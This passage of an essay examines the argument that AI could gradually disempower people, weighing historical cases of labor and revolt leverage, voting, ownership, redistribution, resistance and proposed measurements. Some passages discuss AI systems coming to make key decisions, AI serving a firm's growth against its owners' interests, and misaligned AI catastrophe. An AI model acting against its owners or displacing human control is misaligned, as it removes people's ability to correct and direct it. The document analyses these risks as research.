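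Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Their situation is close to relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment. Both kinds can occur in countries with similar oil incomes, so the source of a government's money can't fully explain which kind its citizens experience.

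### Did workers win rights because employers needed them?

The Black Death looks like a clear case of workers gaining power by becoming scarce. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and workers in England demanded higher wages. Parliament responded in 1351 with a law to hold pay at its level before the plague, but real wages rose over the following century and serfdom gradually disappeared.

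The standard objection is that landowners in Eastern Europe tightened serfdom in the centuries after the plague. The economist Evsey Domar pointed out in 1970 that when workers are scarce, employers have more reason to stop them from leaving. Workers gain from scarcity only if they are free to take a better offer, and that depends on politics. The historian Robert Brenner likewise argued that the balance of power between lords and peasants explains why similar population losses had such different results.

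Slavery shows even more starkly that being useful is not enough to give people power. The economy of the American South depended on the work of enslaved people, who had no political rights.

Scarce labor may still help workers gain political power. Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler compared German-speaking areas hit hard by the Black Death with areas hit less. The hard-hit areas were more likely to develop inclusive local institutions and more equal land ownership, and centuries later they gave fewer votes to the Nazis. Over such a long time, other differences between the areas could explain part of this, but the comparison is at least between areas in the same broader region.

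Workers have also used strikes to win the vote. In April 1893, after the Belgian parliament refused to give all men the vote, the labor movement called a general strike. Parliament gave way within days, and the electorate grew about tenfold, although wealthier and better-educated men got extra votes. The movement struck again in 1902 to end the extra votes, but failed. Employers needed workers just as much in 1902, so the different result must have had other causes, such as the government's willingness to use troops.

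### The threat of revolt

In 2000 Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a theory of why rulers in western Europe shared power. When people threaten to revolt, rulers can promise them money, but people know the rulers may stop paying once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can defend the payments later.

In an invented example of the theory, citizens earn 30 a year under the rulers and would earn 50 a year after a revolt. In years when citizens could revolt, the rulers can raise citizens' income to 60. Under democracy, citizens would earn 55 every year.

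| How often citizens could revolt | Average income with temporary payments | What the rulers do |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | Concede nothing |
| One year in five | 36 | Extend the vote |
| Four years in five | 54 | Keep paying, without extending the vote |

Rulers have to offer the vote when the threat of revolt is rare, because temporary payments would leave citizens worse off than a revolt would. When the threat is almost constant, so are the payments, and citizens have less reason to insist on a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Carvalho (2025) goes further in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, saying that all the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions.

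There is some good evidence that threats of unrest can lead to political reform. In 1830 and 1831, English farm workers attacked threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing Riots. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were then more likely to elect politicians who wanted to reform Parliament. The resulting Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men, though not to the farm workers who had rioted.

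Other researchers doubt that fear explains most cases. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that some members of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to provide public services, such as clean water, instead of favors for a few. Daniel Treisman concluded from the history of democratization since 1800 that rulers chose to share power in at most about a third of cases, and that in the rest they were trying to keep power and made mistakes.

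The theory matters for the argument about AI because a threat of revolt doesn't depend on having a job. Unemployed people can riot, and they may have more reason to. Losing economic usefulness would therefore remove people's power to strike but not their power to revolt. They would lose both only if the government could also watch and suppress them without many human helpers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make this possible, but their claim is about surveillance and weapons, so evidence about wages or jobs can't confirm it.

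People can have political leverage because the state needs their work or because it fears their unrest, and the two are easy to confuse. Agustina Paglayan argues that governments expanded schooling after mass violence in order to teach obedience, which is a response to danger more than to a shortage of skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite her work to support the idea that states built schools because they depended on their citizens.

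### Votes and property without work

The legal right to vote doesn't depend on economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote more often than the young, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that AI would run but people would own. In reply to the worry that such companies would disempower people, it argues that people would keep the vote and could use it to regulate AI and redistribute its profits.

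Retired people are strong evidence that individuals don't need to work to have political influence, but weaker evidence that a whole population could keep its influence if everyone stopped working. Retired people live in countries that still need workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. If nobody worked, the government would not depend on any group of voters for its income.

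Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people could keep their formal rights but lose the influence that goes with them. Politicians might still pass the laws while AI systems wrote, interpreted and enforced them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave Wiblin the example of kings, who once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The example shows that a title can outlast real power. But it doesn't show people losing power without noticing, because English kings lost theirs in open conflict with Parliament's supporters, who beheaded one in 1649 and drove out another in 1688.

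Owning shares could replace wages as a source of income and influence, but only for people who have shares, and many have few or none. People who live entirely on investments would also be more exposed than workers, who can start saving again with the next paycheck if they lose everything. They would depend on courts and governments to protect their property, so who controls the government would matter even more.

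Redistribution has a similar weakness. Governments now depend on their citizens for money. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that dependence would be reversed. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it solves the economic problem by relying more on the political system.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend has lasted for decades because it is popular, but in 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut it by about half. The cut shows that the security of income from the state depends on politics. Alaskans were still far from disempowered, because most had other income and voters could punish politicians for the cut.

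### Loss by everyone or gain by a few

If ordinary people lose influence, somebody else might gain it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, estimates by judgment rather than calculation that the risks they describe are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. The reasoning behind this kind of objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will still be in control and have every reason to stay in control.

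Carvalho also sees the main danger as conflict between people, and asks who will control those who control the AI. In Carvalho's worst case, a few AI companies dominate the world economy and merge with the security services. The elite no longer needs workers, so it has a reason to undo public education and no reason to support a universal income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and proposes strict competition policy as one way to prevent it.

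Kulveit and colleagues reply that even powerful people may have to hand over decisions to AI. A chief executive who overrules a better AI strategist could lose to a competitor who doesn't. On this view, the owners would keep their titles and wealth but gradually stop making the choices that matter. This is possible, but more has to go wrong for it to happen than for power to become concentrated. Competition would have to be too fierce for owners to change course, or the AI would have to serve the company's growth against its owners' interests.

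Handing over decisions isn't always bad. The critique points out that people can be selfish and incompetent, and that AI that reliably shared their aims might govern better and leave them with more control over their lives. Kulveit and colleagues give this possibility little weight. How reassuring it is depends on whether people could take the decisions back.

What we should do depends heavily on whether a small elite or nobody is in charge, even if the difference may matter little to someone who has lost both a job and any influence over the government. Breaking up dominant companies could help against an elite, but it might increase the competition that pushes everyone to hand over decisions.

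### People may not go quietly

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. They describe how one loss causes another but leave out how people fight back. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, so they may organize better than earlier generations did.

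Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over both companies and the public. People might therefore lose influence in some places and not in others. They might even react to abilities they expect AI to gain before it has them, and so change how the technology develops. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

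This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less useful as a prediction. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that governments may crush resistance, and that a failed uprising can leave those in power stronger. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

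Resistance might also need to come early to succeed, while people still have something to withhold. The Hollywood writers could stop production because the studios still needed scripts. If AI had been able to write them well enough, the same strike would have cost the studios much less. This supports both Jedlička's claim that people can change the outcome and Kulveit and colleagues' warning that waiting could make it harder to recover.

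People can also resist by voting, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 gave them an early chance. A strong result for candidates who promised to restrain AI would be some evidence against the idea that nobody will notice until it is too late. The evidence would be weak, though, because people vote on many issues at once, and the winners may not pass or enforce the laws they promised. Most importantly, the country still depended on these voters' work, with unemployment at about 4 percent, so the election can't show how a government would treat people whose work it no longer needed.

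### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track changes in human influence. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

| Measurement | Result that would support the argument | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | It falls furthest where companies use AI most | Rising prices, trade or a few dominant companies |
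| Tax base | Governments get less from wages and more from a few AI companies | A deliberate change in tax policy |
| Success of strikes | Employers keep operating during strikes and concede less | Weaker labor laws |
| Entry to skilled work | Fewer people start careers that lead to scarce expertise, even as output grows | A temporary hiring freeze |

No single row would be conclusive. For example, labor's share of American income fell for decades before generative AI existed, and Americans kept the vote. It would be stronger evidence if several of these measurements shifted at once in the same industries or countries.

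All four measure economic leverage, so researchers would also need to check whether political influence falls with it. To measure that influence, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens had little influence of their own when they disagreed with the rich or with organized interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to separate their influence. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens already had limited influence when the economy still needed their work. Researchers could repeat the comparison in places where governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue, to see whether that influence falls further.

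The gap between workers isn't in the table because it can grow or shrink without changing how much anyone needs workers as a group. In a hospital where surgeons earn five times as much as nurses, both groups have leverage because either can stop most operations by walking out. If AI lets nurses do most of what surgeons do and their pay becomes equal, they can still stop operations by walking out together, as long as the hospital needs people. If AI runs the hospital alone, there is also no pay gap, but there are no workers left to strike.

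A skill gap can still affect workers' power indirectly. Workers with similar pay and problems may find it easier to organize, while a few irreplaceable experts might bargain only for themselves. We would need to know what employers could do without these workers to tell which is happening.
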